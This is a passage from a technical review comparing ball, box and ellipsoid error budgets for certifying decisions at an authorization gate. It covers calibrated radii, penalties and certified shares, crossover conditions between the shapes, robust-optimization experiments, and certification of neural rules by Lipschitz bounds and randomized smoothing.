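- **Correct for the selection itself.** Liang and colleagues offer methods that choose and calibrate on the same data with a finite-sample guarantee. Hegazy and colleagues use a correction based on stability, the idea that a choice does less harm if it hardly changes when the data change slightly.
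- **Include the new case in the selection.** This is the second method of Bao, Hu and colleagues, which restores the full guarantee.

The last method restores the symmetry that the proof needs by giving the new error the same influence on the choice of shape as each of the 199 known ones. For each possible value of the new error, the method adds that value to the known errors, chooses a shape using all 200, and keeps the value in the budget if its score under that shape is low enough. Numerical data have infinitely many possible values to try, so the method needs an approximation. Different values can also lead to different shapes, so the budget may combine pieces of the ball, the box and the ellipsoid. None of the three penalty formulas holds for such a budget, which is a drawback for an authorization gate.

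With only three shapes, the simplest method is to pick one using the scale records. The more elaborate methods are useful when there are many candidates and few records.

### Why not equal volume?

Volume is the other common way to compare budgets. Hong and colleagues prefer the smallest-volume set with the required coverage, because a smaller set tends to leave a planner more options. Liang and colleagues likewise choose the model with the narrowest sets. But a set with a small volume can still have a large penalty. Bao, Hu and colleagues similarly object that width is not directly relevant to the risk of the resulting decision.

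Volume depends equally on the error limits in every direction, whereas a linear rule responds to errors in only one direction. For the payment rule, a box with limits of 0.10 in risk and 300 euros in spending has the same area as a box with limits of 0.02 and 1,500 euros, but the first has a penalty of 10 + 6 = 16 points and the second has a penalty of 2 + 30 = 32. If the record also contains a field that the rule ignores, doubling the limit on that field doubles the volume of the box without changing the penalty.

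The shape with the smaller volume can give the larger penalty. With six independent normal errors and 95% coverage, the radius r is 2.63 for the box and 3.55 for the ellipsoid, and the ellipsoid has about half the volume of the box. But for a rule that uses only one field, such as the cap on daily spending, the penalty is r times that field's scale, so the ellipsoid's penalty is 35% larger.

Comparing the shapes by volume makes more sense when nobody knows yet which rules the budget will be used for. A planner in robust optimization is partly in that position, but an authorization gate has fixed weights, so the penalties can be compared directly.

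## Which shape leaves the most decisions certified: a worked comparison

Suppose a record has four numerical fields whose errors are independent and normally distributed around zero. Two fields are noisy, with a standard deviation of 0.055 on the normalized scale, and two are quiet, with a standard deviation of 0.019. These values are the 95th-percentile errors of two fields in the card transactions of Delattre and colleagues. The example uses them as standard deviations to keep their ratio, 2.9 to 1. For normal errors, the true standard deviations would be about half as large, which would roughly halve all the penalties below but leave the order of the shapes unchanged.

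### Three radii for 95% coverage

When the distribution of the errors is known, the radii follow from probability theory and the operator needs no calibration data.

The box contains the error if all four fields stay within r standard deviations. Since the fields are independent, each must do so with probability 0.95^(1/4), or 98.73%. A normal variable stays within 2.491 standard deviations of its mean with that probability, so r = 2.491.

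For the ellipsoid, we divide each error by its scale, square the results and add them up. The sum follows the chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom. A standard table, *The χ2 distribution*, gives its 95th percentile as 9.488, so r = √9.488 = 3.080.

The ball takes more work because it adds the squared errors without dividing by the scales first. Fortunately, the squares of two independent normal errors with the same standard deviation s add up to an exponential variable with mean 2s². The noisy pair therefore contributes an exponential variable with mean 2 × 0.055² = 0.00605, and the quiet pair one with mean 2 × 0.019² = 0.000722. *On the density for sums of independent exponential, Erlang and gamma variates* (2020) gives the density of such a sum when the means differ. Integrating it gives the probability that the squared length of the error exceeds t:

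(0.00605·e^(−t/0.00605) − 0.000722·e^(−t/0.000722)) / (0.00605 − 0.000722).

This probability is 5% at t = 0.01889, and the radius is the square root of t, 0.13745. The term for the quiet pair is too small to matter there, so you can solve the equation with a single logarithm. If the scales don't come in pairs, simulating many errors is easier.

The three budgets now have the same coverage, but they allow very different errors in a single field.

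| Shape | Radius | Largest error in a noisy field | Largest error in a quiet field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global ball | 0.1375 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Weighted box | 2.491 | 0.137 | 0.047 |
| Diagonal ellipsoid | 3.080 | 0.169 | 0.059 |

The ball lets a quiet field be wrong by more than seven of its standard deviations, which practically never happens. The ellipsoid allows larger errors than the box in any single field, but not in all fields at once.

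### Penalties and certified shares

Multiplying both sides of a rule by a positive constant doesn't change which decisions pass, so we can rescale the weights so that Σw_i² = 1. The ball's penalty then equals its radius for every rule.

For example, if a rule weights all four fields equally, with w_i = 0.5, an error of one standard deviation moves the score by 0.0275 in a noisy field and by 0.0095 in a quiet one. The box penalty is the sum of these four effects, 0.074, multiplied by 2.491, which gives 0.184. The ellipsoid penalty is the square root of the sum of their squares, 0.0411, multiplied by 3.080, which gives 0.127.

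To turn penalties into certified shares, suppose the safety margins are spread evenly from 0 to 0.4. The certified share is then 1 − penalty/0.4. This is a share of only the decisions that satisfy the rule on the observed record, since a decision with a negative margin cannot be certified under any budget.

| Fields the rule uses | Penalty: ball | box | ellipsoid | Certified: ball | box | ellipsoid |
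|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four equally | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.127 | 65.6% | 53.9% | 68.3% |
| Two quiet | 0.137 | 0.067 | 0.059 | 65.6% | 83.3% | 85.4% |
| Two noisy | 0.137 | 0.194 | 0.169 | 65.6% | 51.6% | 57.6% |
| One quiet | 0.137 | 0.047 | 0.059 | 65.6% | 88.2% | 85.4% |
| One noisy | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.169 | 65.6% | 65.7% | 57.6% |

The best shape depends on which fields the rule uses. The ellipsoid certifies the most decisions when the rule uses all four fields or the two quiet ones, the ball when it uses the two noisy ones, and the box when it uses a single field, though the box and the ball are practically tied if that field is noisy. The simple average over the five rules is 65.6% for the ball, 68.5% for the box and 70.9% for the ellipsoid, but it is only relevant to a bank that uses the five rules equally often. The ellipsoid also came first in the experiment by Delattre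 and colleagues, on a policy with six fields.

For any one rule, the ranking of the shapes doesn't depend on how the margins are distributed. The shape with the smallest penalty certifies every decision that the others certify, and the distribution determines only how many more it certifies. If the margins ran from 0 to 0.2 instead, the ellipsoid would certify 36.6% of decisions for the rule on all four fields, and the box would certify 7.8%. If every margin were above 0.2, all three shapes would certify everything.

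The pattern in the table is easier to see when margins are measured in standard deviations of the score error, w·e. With independent errors, this standard deviation is √(Σs_i²w_i²), which also appears in the ellipsoid's penalty, so the ellipsoid requires a margin of 3.08 standard deviations for every rule. The box requires from 2.49, for a rule on one field, to 4.98, for a rule in which all four fields have equal effects. The ball requires only 2.5 for rules on noisy fields but 7.2 for rules on quiet ones, so it is strictest where the data are most reliable.

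If a bank has only one rule and sets the margin for it directly, 1.645 standard deviations are enough, because the score error exceeds that in only 5% of cases. The ellipsoid's penalty is larger because the same budget also covers every other linear rule.

Statisticians face the same choice when they compare the averages of several groups. NIST's *Scheffe's method* gives an example with four groups and 20 measurements. Scheffé's method, which is based on an ellipsoid, allows a margin of 3.12 standard errors for every weighted comparison of the averages. Tukey's method covers only differences between pairs of groups. For one pair, its interval is 4.18 wide, compared with 4.54 for Scheffé's. NIST prefers Tukey's method for comparing only pairs and Scheffé's for making many kinds of comparison.

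### When the box has a smaller penalty than the ellipsoid

Write v_i = s_i·w_i for the effect of one error scale in field i. The box has the smaller penalty when

2.491·Σ|v_i| < 3.080·√(Σv_i²),

which is the same as

Σ|v_i| / √(Σv_i²) < 3.080/2.491 = 1.24.

The left side measures how widely the rule spreads its dependence over the fields. It equals 1 for a rule that uses a single field and √m for a rule in which m fields have equal effects, so its square is a kind of field count. *Estimating Unknown Sparsity in Compressed Sensing* (2012) uses the same squared ratio as the "effective" number of coordinates of a signal, because counting the nonzero entries gives a tiny entry the same weight as a large one.

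In a four-field record, the box is better only if the rule effectively depends on fewer than about 1.5 fields, since 1.24² is about 1.5. In a six-field record, the ratio of the radii is 3.548/2.631, or about 1.35, so the limit is about 1.8 fields. In both cases, the ellipsoid is better for a rule with as few as two equally important fields.

The effects determine the result, so the weights alone can be misleading. A rule with equal weights on one noisy and one quiet field has effects in the ratio 0.055 to 0.019, so it effectively depends on 1.6 fields rather than two. That is barely above the limit, so the ellipsoid's penalty is only slightly smaller than the box's, at 0.127 compared with 0.130. For any rule on two fields of a four-field record, the box is better if the smaller effect is less than 29% of the larger one. For a six-field record, the threshold is 52%.

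To compare the shapes fairly on the payment rule from the earlier sections, we give both 95% coverage, assuming independent normal errors. The box's penalty is then 24.6 points. The ellipsoid needs a radius of 2.45, so its penalty is 19.1 points, 22% smaller than the box's. At equal radius, it was 29% smaller. The original payment had a margin of only 10 points, so it goes to a reviewer under either shape.

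The box's disadvantage is also larger than its advantage. In the four-field example, it needs 0.011 less margin on the rule with one quiet field but 0.058 more on the rule with all four fields. When a bank's decisions are divided between these two rules, with margins spread as before, the box certifies more decisions overall only if over 84% of the bank's decisions fall under the single-field rule.

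These results qualify the common view that a box is the cautious choice, which *Robust limit analysis theory for computing worst-case limit loads under uncertainties* states for sets of equal radius. Qi (2025), in *Robust Control with Gradient Uncertainty*, reaches the same conclusion at equal radius for a controller when the value of a small change in its situation is uncertain, because Σ|v_i| is never less than √(Σv_i²). At equal coverage, however, the ellipsoid's radius is 24% larger than the box's in the four-field example. For a rule on one field, the two expressions are equal, so the larger radius makes the ellipsoid the more cautious choice.

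Work on confidence bands, which give a range for each of several estimates at once, supports the box for single-field rules. Projection bands get their limits by projecting a joint region, such as an ellipsoid, onto each estimate. In *Simultaneous confidence bands*, Montiel Olea and Plagborg-Møller prove that a band built like the weighted box is narrower than these in large samples, even when the model is nonlinear.

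### When the ellipsoid has a smaller penalty than the ball

The ellipsoid has a smaller penalty than the ball when

3.080·√(Σs_i²w_i²) < 0.1375·√(Σw_i²),

or, after dividing,

√(Σs_i²w_i² / Σw_i²) < 0.1375/3.080 = 0.0446.

The left side is the root-mean-square error scale of the rule's fields, with each field counted in proportion to its squared weight. It is 0.019 for any rule that uses only quiet fields, 0.055 for any that uses only noisy ones, and 0.041 for the rule that uses all four equally. In this example, the ball is better when more than 61% of the total squared weight is on the noisy fields.

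A ball of equal coverage can have a smaller penalty than the ellipsoid for noisy fields because the two budgets leave out different errors. The ball includes practically every error that the quiet fields can produce, so almost all of the 5% it misses are cases with large errors in the noisy fields. Its smaller penalty for those fields comes with less protection against their errors. The ellipsoid gives errors in either kind of field equal weight if they are the same number of standard deviations, so it needs more room than the ball for the noisy fields and much less for the quiet ones.

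The difference between the two shapes grows as the scales become more unequal, and which shape does better depends on which fields have the most weight in the rules. Reducing the penalty for quiet fields helps only if some rules depend mainly on those fields.

By the same kind of calculation, the box has a smaller penalty than the ball when Σs_i|w_i| / √(Σw_i²) is below 0.1375/2.491 = 0.0552. A rule on one noisy field has a ratio of 0.055, which explains the near tie in the table. The near tie is a coincidence of the chosen scales.

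### How the radii grow with the number of fields

The box and the ellipsoid both need a larger radius when the record has more fields, but the ellipsoid's radius grows much faster. The table assumes independent normal errors and 95% coverage.

| Fields in the record | Box radius | Ellipsoid radius | Box is better below this effective number of fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.24 | 2.45 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.49 | 3.08 | 1.5 |
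| 6 | 2.63 | 3.55 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 2.80 | 4.28 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 3.02 | 5.60 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 3.47 | 11.15 | 10.3 |

Each field adds 1 on average to the sum of squares that defines the ellipsoid, so with k fields the radius grows roughly like √k. The box depends only on the largest standardized error, which is usually not much larger among 100 normal errors than among 50. *Confidence Regions for Multiple Outcomes, Effect Modifiers, and Other Multiple Comparisons* (Zivich, Cole and colleagues, 2025) gives Bonferroni limits of 2.24 standard errors for two quantities, 3.29 for 50 and 4.06 for 1,000. These are slightly wider than the box's limits for independent errors. An ellipsoid for 1,000 fields would need a radius of about 32.8.

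This growth can change which shape is better even when the rule stays the same. For a rule that uses two equally important fields, the ellipsoid is better if the record has at most seven fields and the box is better if it has eight or more, even though the rule doesn't use the additional fields.

Unused fields also use up margin. Suppose the record has only the two noisy fields, and the operator adds the two quiet ones and recalibrates to 95%. The penalty for rules that use only the noisy fields rises by 2% under the ball, 11% under the box and 26% under the ellipsoid. If the record instead starts with the quiet fields and gains the noisy ones, the penalty for rules that use only the quiet fields rises by the same 11% and 26% under the box and the ellipsoid, but it nearly triples under the ball, from 0.047 to 0.137. An operator should therefore leave out of the budget any field that no rule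 uses, since errors in such a field can't make a decision unsafe.

Choosing the wrong shape increases the penalty more when records have more fields. For a rule on one field, the ellipsoid's penalty is 1.24 times the box's with four fields in the record and 3.2 times with 100. For a rule in which every field has the same effect, the box's penalty is 1.6 times the ellipsoid's with four fields and 3.1 times with 100.

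*(Visualizing) Plausible Treatment Effect Paths* (2025) plots the ratio of an ellipsoid's volume to that of a box with equal coverage against the number of estimated quantities. For independent normal errors, the ellipsoid has 72% of the box's volume with four fields and about 17% with ten, but its disadvantage on single-field rules grows over the same range.

The ball has no such table because its radius depends on the scales of the fields as well as their number. If the record grows while half its fields stay noisy and half quiet, the ball and the ellipsoid both eventually grow like √k. The threshold between them falls from 0.0446 towards 0.0411, the root-mean-square scale of the whole record. So in a large record, the ellipsoid is better than the ball for rules whose fields are more accurate than the record as a whole, and worse for rules whose fields are less accurate.

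### Why no shape is best for every rule

The split result in the four-field example doesn't depend on its particular numbers. All three shapes are closed and convex (a convex set contains the whole straight line between any two of its points). If errors of every size and direction are possible, however rare, then any two different budgets of this kind with equal coverage each include some error that the other leaves out. Otherwise one would contain the other, and the larger one would have higher coverage.

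For any point outside a closed convex set, there is a linear function that is larger at that point than anywhere in the set. A rule whose weights are that function's coefficients has a larger penalty under the budget that includes the point than under the one that leaves it out. The same argument works with the two budgets exchanged, so each has the larger penalty for some rule. This holds for tilted ellipsoids too, and the errors need not be normal or independent.

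Zivich and colleagues plot a case of this kind, using a trial that compared treatment with two HIV drugs to treatment with one. They draw a rectangle and an ellipse, each with 95% joint coverage, for the effects on two types of immune cell. The ellipse has the smaller area, but each region contains some pairs of effects that the other does not.

A bank may have no rule that points in the direction where its preferred shape does badly. If all its rules combine several fields with similar effects, the ellipsoid can have a smaller penalty than the box for all of them. The argument shows only that no shape can be recommended in general, without looking at the rules.

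Robust optimization also gives mixed results. In an experiment in *Smooth Uncertainty Sets* (2025), where lower values were better, planning against a box gave the lowest average values, while planning against an ellipsoid gave the lowest maximum values. The ellipsoid mostly did better overall because the box's maximum values were much higher.

The condition that every error must be possible matters because errors that share a cause can violate it. Suppose the four errors always move together, so that each is the same number of standard deviations from zero. The box then needs a radius of only 1.96, as for a single field. The sum of squares for the ellipsoid is four times the square of that common number, so its radius is 2 × 1.96 = 3.92. The box fits inside the ellipsoid, with its corners touching the surface, so its penalty is no larger than the ellipsoid's for any rule.

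Weaker dependence moves the crossover in the same direction. If the two noisy errors always move together, and so do the two quiet ones, but the pairs are independent, the radii are 2.24 for the box and 3.46 for the ellipsoid. The box is then better for rules that effectively depend on fewer than 2.4 fields, compared with 1.5 when all four errors are independent. It would now be the better choice for a rule with two equally important fields.

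Zivich and colleagues found a large reduction of this kind when they estimated a treatment's effect at 1,000 closely spaced values of a patient's initial cell count. Neighbouring estimates were highly correlated, and a box that accounted for the correlation needed a limit of about 2.80 standard errors, compared with 4.06 under the Bonferroni correction. The crossover limits for independent errors therefore understate how well the box performs on a payment record in which one outdated exchange rate affects several money fields. Radii calibrated on whole past records already account for such correlation.

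## What experiments have found at equal coverage

Delattre and colleagues compared the three shapes on a written policy whose conditions are linear in six numerical fields. They certified decisions with the exact test for each shape. They set each radius on one part of their fault data, froze it, and measured the coverage on a separate part. Five random seeds gave these results:

| Shape | Coverage of new errors | Certified autonomy | False allows |
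|---|---|---|---|
| Global ball | about 95% | 0.45 | about 3.8% |
| Weighted box | about 95% | 0.48 | about 3.8% |
| Diagonal ellipsoid | about 95% | 0.62 | about 3.8% |

The ellipsoid scored 38% higher than the ball and 29% higher than the box. The box was hardly better than the ball, although it uses as many error scales as the ellipsoid. Most of the ellipsoid's gain therefore came from how it combines the scales, which rules out errors that are large in every field at once, rather than from knowing the typical error in each field.

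The paper advises operators to set a separate tolerance for each field. Taken literally, that advice produces a box, which in this comparison gained only 3 of the 17 points that separate the ball from the ellipsoid.

### Why the ellipsoid may have come first

Delattre and colleagues don't explain the ranking, except to point to the 2.9-fold difference in error between two fields of the card data. The crossover rules from the worked comparison suggest an explanation, but it is an interpretation because it depends on details the paper doesn't give. In a six-field record, the ellipsoid has a smaller penalty than the box for any rule that effectively depends on more than about 1.8 fields. A policy that combines several fields can easily meet this condition.

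The scores can also be used to estimate the effective number of fields. Suppose the errors are independent and normal, the scores are shares of the decisions that satisfy the policy as observed, and the margins of those decisions are spread evenly from zero. The uncertified shares are then proportional to the penalties, so the box's penalty was 1.37 times the ellipsoid's (0.52/0.38). For a six-field record at 95% coverage, this ratio equals 2.631/3.548 times the square root of the effective number of fields. That gives about 3.4 fields, which is plausible for a policy with six.

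The box's narrow lead over the ball is harder to explain. Suppose a rule weights all six fields equally, and three are as noisy as the noisy fields in the worked comparison while the other three are as quiet as the quiet ones. The penalties are then 0.146 for the ellipsoid, 0.157 for the ball and 0.238 for the box, which puts the ball well ahead of the box. The box would beat the ball only if the policy relied more on the accurate fields, the error scales were more unequal, or the errors were correlated.

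### What the scores are shares of

Delattre and colleagues describe these scores as shares of the decisions that are safe throughout the budget. But an exact test always scores 1.00 by that measure, as it does in several of their other experiments. The scores of 0.45, 0.48 and 0.62 must therefore have a different denominator, which the paper doesn't specify.

The same thing happens in their experiment on French social-housing rules, where the exact test scores 0.34 with a radius of 0.03 and 0.22 with a radius of 0.10, again under the label for the share of safe decisions. Delattre and colleagues also use "certified autonomy" for the share of all decisions (46.1% for processor loads, for example), but they don't say whether the six-field scores are shares of all decisions.

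The denominator is most likely either all records or only the records that satisfy the policy as observed. The ratios between the shapes are the same either way, because every certified record satisfies the policy as observed. The denominator could also be the records that are safe over a fixed reference budget, such as the ball of radius 0.10 that the paper uses elsewhere. The ratios could then differ, because certified records outside that group wouldn't count.

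An operator can't estimate the savings in staff time from the published scores, because the savings depend heavily on which denominator the scores use. If the scores are shares of all records, replacing the ball with the ellipsoid reduces the decisions the system can't make itself from 55 to 38 per 100, a drop of 31%. If the scores are shares of the records that satisfy the policy as observed, and only half of all records do, the number falls from 77.5 to 69 per 100, a drop of 11%.

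### What the false allows suggest about the errors

A false-allow rate of 3.8% is surprisingly high for budgets that cover 95% of errors. Delattre and colleagues attribute it to the 5% of errors beyond the calibrated radius, but such an error makes a certified action unsafe only if it raises the score by more than the margin. If the policy has a single threshold and, for any record, errors of a given size are equally likely to raise or lower the score, at most half of the uncovered errors can cause false allows. This limits false allows to 2.5% of certified decisions.

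With independent normal errors, the rate would be far lower still, because the ellipsoid requires a margin of 3.55 standard deviations of the score error and a normal error exceeds that in about one case in 5,000. So the errors in the experiment must have been quite different from those in the worked comparison, unless the researchers deliberately chose harmful ones. This also makes the estimate of 3.4 effective fields very rough.

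One possible explanation is that a few errors were so large that they fell outside every shape. The paper's other experiments include such faults. When a cache confused two keys and returned the wrong entry, for example, the 95th-percentile error was about 1.2, or twelve times the standard radius. Such a fault is also likely to do harm in a certified case, because the gate certifies records with unusually low scores, and the true record will often score higher. If such faults caused most of the uncovered errors, they would also explain why all three shapes had the same false-allow rate, which equal coverage doesn't guarantee. However, the paper doesn't say which faults went into the six-field comparison.

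It also leaves out the policy's weights, the number of calibration records and the variation between seeds. In another experiment with five seeds, Delattre and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.010 to 0.018 for certified shares of about 0.07. That experiment used a learned gate, so the figures are only a rough guide. If the six-field scores vary by a similar amount, the box's 0.03 lead over the ball could be partly chance, but the ellipsoid's 0.14 lead over the box would be too large to explain this way.

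The comparison comes from one preprint and uses one policy. The researchers promised to release their code but had not done so when they published the paper. The results are reasonable evidence that an ellipsoid can certify considerably more decisions than a box or a ball at the same coverage. They are weak evidence of how large the gain would be for a different policy, and they can't show how often the ellipsoid certifies the most decisions.

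### Comparisons from robust optimization

Researchers in robust optimization have compared boxes and ellipsoids for longer, but they instead measure how well a choice made before the data are known performs afterwards. *Algorithms and Uncertainty Sets for Data-Driven Robust Shortest Path Problems* (Chassein, Dokka and Goerigk, 2018) does this for car journeys in Chicago. *Smooth Uncertainty Sets* contains three further experiments, which also test a new shape called the smooth set. This is a box with additional limits on how much related quantities, such as the delays on neighbouring roads, may differ.

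| Experiment | Sets compared | How the researchers set the sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Six-field policy (2026) | ball, box, diagonal ellipsoid | equal measured coverage, about 95% |
| Chicago journeys (2018) | box, full ellipsoid, diagonal ellipsoid and four others | 20 sizes per set, coverage not matched |
| Chicago journeys (2025) | two boxes, diagonal ellipsoid, smooth set | a range of sizes, coverage not matched |
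| Retail stock (2025) | box, rotated box, full ellipsoid, smooth set | equal nominal probability |
| Energy use (2025) | full ellipsoid, smooth set | measured coverage of at least 95% |

The six-field policy is the only experiment here that compares a box with an ellipsoid at equal measured coverage.

#### Journeys through Chicago

Dokka and Goerigk's *An Experimental Comparison of Uncertainty Sets for Robust Shortest Path Problems* (2017), an earlier version of the Chicago study, objected that researchers had been choosing uncertainty sets for theoretical reasons, such as how easy the resulting problem is to solve. It used one day of traffic data, whereas the 2018 study used 46 days, with measurements every 15 minutes on a network of 1,308 road sections.

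Chassein and colleagues built the sets from three quarters of the 271 measurements taken on weekday mornings between 8 and 10. For 200 random pairs of start and destination, they computed the route with the shortest worst-case travel time under each set. They then calculated the average and worst travel times on these routes, including for the measurements they had held back.

The ellipsoids gave some of the best combinations of average and worst travel time, and still did well on the held-back mornings. The boxes generally did poorly. Enlarging the box didn't lower the worst travel time, which a larger set is supposed to do in exchange for a somewhat higher average. The researchers still considered small boxes a reasonable choice because they are quick to compute. They found the same pattern for evenings, Tuesdays, weekends and the complete data.

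A box can lead a planner to choose a bad route. Suppose two routes take the same time on average. The first has one unreliable road that can add 10 minutes, and the second has ten roads that can each add 2 minutes. With a box, the worst-case delay is the sum of the delays, which is 10 minutes for the first route and 20 for the second, so the planner chooses the first. With an ellipsoid with r = 1, it is 10 minutes for the first and √(10 × 2²), about 6.3, for the second, so the planner chooses the second. This is the better choice if the delays are unrelated, because all ten roads will hardly ever be slow on the same trip.

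On these journeys, the full ellipsoid and the diagonal one performed almost identically, even though traffic delays are often correlated and the full ellipsoid can tilt to follow the correlations. The average travel times differed by less than 0.002% and the worst ones by less than 0.005%.

The sets in this study had very different coverage. The largest box extended from the lowest to the highest observed time on every road section, so it contained every measurement used to build it. The largest ellipsoid allowed a sum of squared standardized errors of up to 10. Each road section with a varying travel time adds 1 to that sum on average, and most of the 1,308 sections had varying times, so even the largest diagonal ellipsoid can have contained few, if any, of the measurements.

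The ellipsoid could still produce good routes because a planner only needs the set to rank the options. Changing the set's size changes how heavily the planner weighs reliability against average speed. An authorization gate's guarantee, however, depends on the actual error being inside the budget, so the same ellipsoid would guarantee almost nothing there. The Chicago results therefore support the ellipsoid's way of combining errors, but they don't show what share of decisions it would certify at 95% coverage.

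*Smooth Uncertainty Sets* used the same morning data and the same 200 pairs, with ten random splits into 80% for building the sets and 20% for testing. It included two boxes, one scaled by the largest observed deviations and the other by standard deviations. The first did better on the test data, so the scaling mattered even when the shape was the same. The smooth set did better than both boxes. It did about as well as the diagonal ellipsoid when average travel time was at most 2% above that of a plan that ignored uncertainty.

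#### Stock for a group of retailers

The same study contains the experiment mentioned earlier, in which the box gave the lowest average costs and the ellipsoid the lowest maximum costs. Retailers order stock before they know the demand. Afterwards they can ship goods to one another, and they pay for unsold stock and unmet demand. The researchers varied the nominal probability that demand falls outside the set from 1% to 50%. At each level they generated 20 random problems and tested every plan on 10,000 simulated demands, which were normally distributed and correlated.

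At equal coverage, an ellipsoid allows a larger deviation in any single quantity than a box does, so a planner who uses it may keep more stock at each shop. The extra stock costs money on ordinary days but helps when demand is extreme, which may explain why the ellipsoid had a higher average cost and a lower maximum cost. This experiment used a full ellipsoid that followed the known correlations, so a diagonal one might have done worse. Neither average nor maximum cost measures how many decisions a gate can certify.

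Giving a box and an ellipsoid the same nominal coverage doesn't guarantee that their actual coverage is equal. *Certifying Distributionally Robust Decisions from Projection Observations* (Ahadi and Paynabar, 2026) shows how they can differ. Its procedure uses noisy measurements to select the least risky option, or returns "unresolved" if the data don't support a choice. The paper defines both a box and an ellipsoid of plausible values at the same permitted error rate. It calculates the box from general inequalities, dividing the permitted error among all the measured quantities and all the times the data are checked. It sets the ellipsoid's radius using the exact distribution of the estimates. The box's limits are therefore wider than its nominal level requires. If the box certified fewer decisions, the cause could be this cautious calculation rather than its shape.

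#### Energy use in Chinese cities

*Smooth Uncertainty Sets* compared a smooth set with a full ellipsoid, both built from monthly energy consumption on a grid of one-kilometre squares, and measured coverage by counting the held-out records each set contained. To contain at least 95% of these records, the ellipsoid had to be one to two orders of magnitude larger than the smooth set on the study's measures of size.

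The researchers attribute this partly to having too few records to estimate the correlations between so many squares. The correction that made the ellipsoid usable also weakened the correlations the ellipsoid was supposed to capture. The experiment included neither a box nor a diagonal ellipsoid, and it compared the size of the sets rather than the decisions based on them. But it does show that a full ellipsoid can need to be much larger to reach 95% coverage when its matrix is poorly estimated. A diagonal ellipsoid avoids this problem because it needs only one scale per field.

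## Certifying a learned decision rule instead of a written one

A bank may know which past payments were fraudulent without being able to write down what distinguishes them. It can then train a neural network on those cases. The network turns a record x into a score h(x), and the system approves the payment if the score is positive. This score replaces the safety margin b − w·x used with a written rule.

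Some learned rules are still linear, and the exact test works for them as before. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) gives an example in which a linear classifier works on learned combinations of the inputs. Multiplying the two sets of weights gives one weight per input, and the usual box and ball penalties can be calculated from these. In most networks, however, the effect of a field changes from record to record, so there is no simple formula for the worst error. Three kinds of methods can still provide a guarantee, and each suits some shapes better than others.

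### Lipschitz bounds

A function has a Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance d never changes the output by more than L·d. For any error e of length at most r, this gives

h(x + e) ≥ h(x) − L·(length of e) ≥ h(x) − L·r.

If h(x) > L·r, the score is positive for every record in the ball. For the linear score b − w·x, the smallest valid L is the length of w, which gives the exact ball test again, apart from ties. For a network, L has to hold everywhere, including where the score changes fastest, so the test may refuse a record even though the score hardly changes around it.

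Delattre and colleagues build their network from orthogonal layers, which don't stretch distances, so L = 1. With their standard radius of 0.10, the score has to exceed 0.10 for every plausible category.

An ellipsoid requires only one extra division per field if the network is trained on fields divided by their error scales. As in the exact test, this division turns the ellipsoid into a ball of radius r, so the condition is again h > L·r, where L now applies to the rescaled fields. If the bank later changes the scales relative to one another, it has to retrain the network or accept a looser bound.

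Rescaling the inputs can also affect how well the network learns the policy. On the processor-load data, Delattre and colleagues multiplied all numerical inputs by 4. This quadrupled the score required for a given radius, but it let the network follow the policy's threshold more closely. The gate then certified every decision that was safe throughout the budget. In another experiment, factors of 4 or more produced false allows when the budget permitted two or more category errors. Dividing by s_i multiplies each field by a different factor, so an operator who does this should recheck how well the network matches the policy.

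#### When the bound is in the wrong units

Suppose the bank buys a trained network that comes with a Euclidean bound in the original units. The bound only covers balls, so the bank has to enclose its budget in a ball and use that ball's radius in the test. The result for the four-field example from the worked comparison follows.

| Budget with 95% coverage | Radius of the enclosing ball | Errors inside that ball |
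|---|---|---|
| Global ball | 0.137 | 95.0% |
| Diagonal ellipsoid | 0.169 | 99.0% |
| Weighted box | 0.205 | 99.9% |

The ellipsoid's radius is its longest half-axis, 3.080 × 0.055 ≈ 0.169. The box's radius is the distance from its centre to a corner, 2.491 × √(2 × 0.055² + 2 × 0.019²) ≈ 0.205. With L = 1, a payment with a score of 0.15 passes only if the bank declared a ball.

The ball is the best choice here, whatever the error scales are. If a budget covers 95% of errors, any centred ball that contains it also covers at least 95%, so that ball can't be smaller than the smallest centred ball with 95% coverage. Estimating separate error scales would only give the bank a stricter test.

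#### The box needs a different constant

In the rescaled units, a box limits the error's largest entry rather than its length. The matching Lipschitz constant limits how much the score can change when every field moves by up to one unit at once. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) derives a certified radius for a general p-norm this way, from a Lipschitz constant measured in the same norm.

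If only the Euclidean constant is available in the rescaled units, the box again has to go inside a ball. The box's corners are r·√k from the centre, which is 4.98 with four fields and 6.44 with six. The ellipsoid's radius is 3.08 with four fields and 3.55 with six. The ellipsoid always needs the smaller ball, because in these units it is a ball itself. A box is therefore worth considering only if the network has a bound in the box's own norm.

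### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works even when an operator can't retrain a network or inspect its layers, because it needs only the network's answers. The gate adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every field, runs the network on many noisy copies of the record, and estimates the probability p that the network approves. The smoothed rule approves the record if p is at least a threshold τ.

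If the true record is at most r away from the observed one, its own approval probability is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

A linear rule shows where the formula comes from. If the record is a distance m inside the rule's boundary, the rule approves a noisy copy with probability p = Φ(m/σ). An error of length r can bring the record at most r closer to the boundary, which reduces p to Φ((m − r)/σ) at worst. For any other rule with the same starting probability, p can fall no further, because smoothing limits the change in Φ⁻¹(p) to 1/σ per unit of distance, even if the network itself had no Lipschitz bound.

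Delattre and colleagues use r = σ = 0.10 and τ = 0.90. Since Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28 and r/σ is 1, Φ⁻¹(p) must be at least 2.28, so the network must approve at least 98.9% of noisy copies. For a linear rule, the record must therefore be at least 0.228 from the boundary, whereas the exact test requires only 0.10.

The gate also has to prove from a finite sample that p is high enough. At τ = 0.95, the required p rises to 99.59%. With 2,000 samples for each of eight category combinations and a 0.1% chance of error per decision, even 2,000 approvals out of 2,000 prove only that p is at least about 99.55%, so no decision can pass. This probably explains why smoothing certified nothing at that setting in any of the paper's three test domains. Less noise would reduce the extra distance required but would take more samples. With σ = 0.05 and τ = 0.90, the gate would need over 17,000 approvals in a row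 for each combination.

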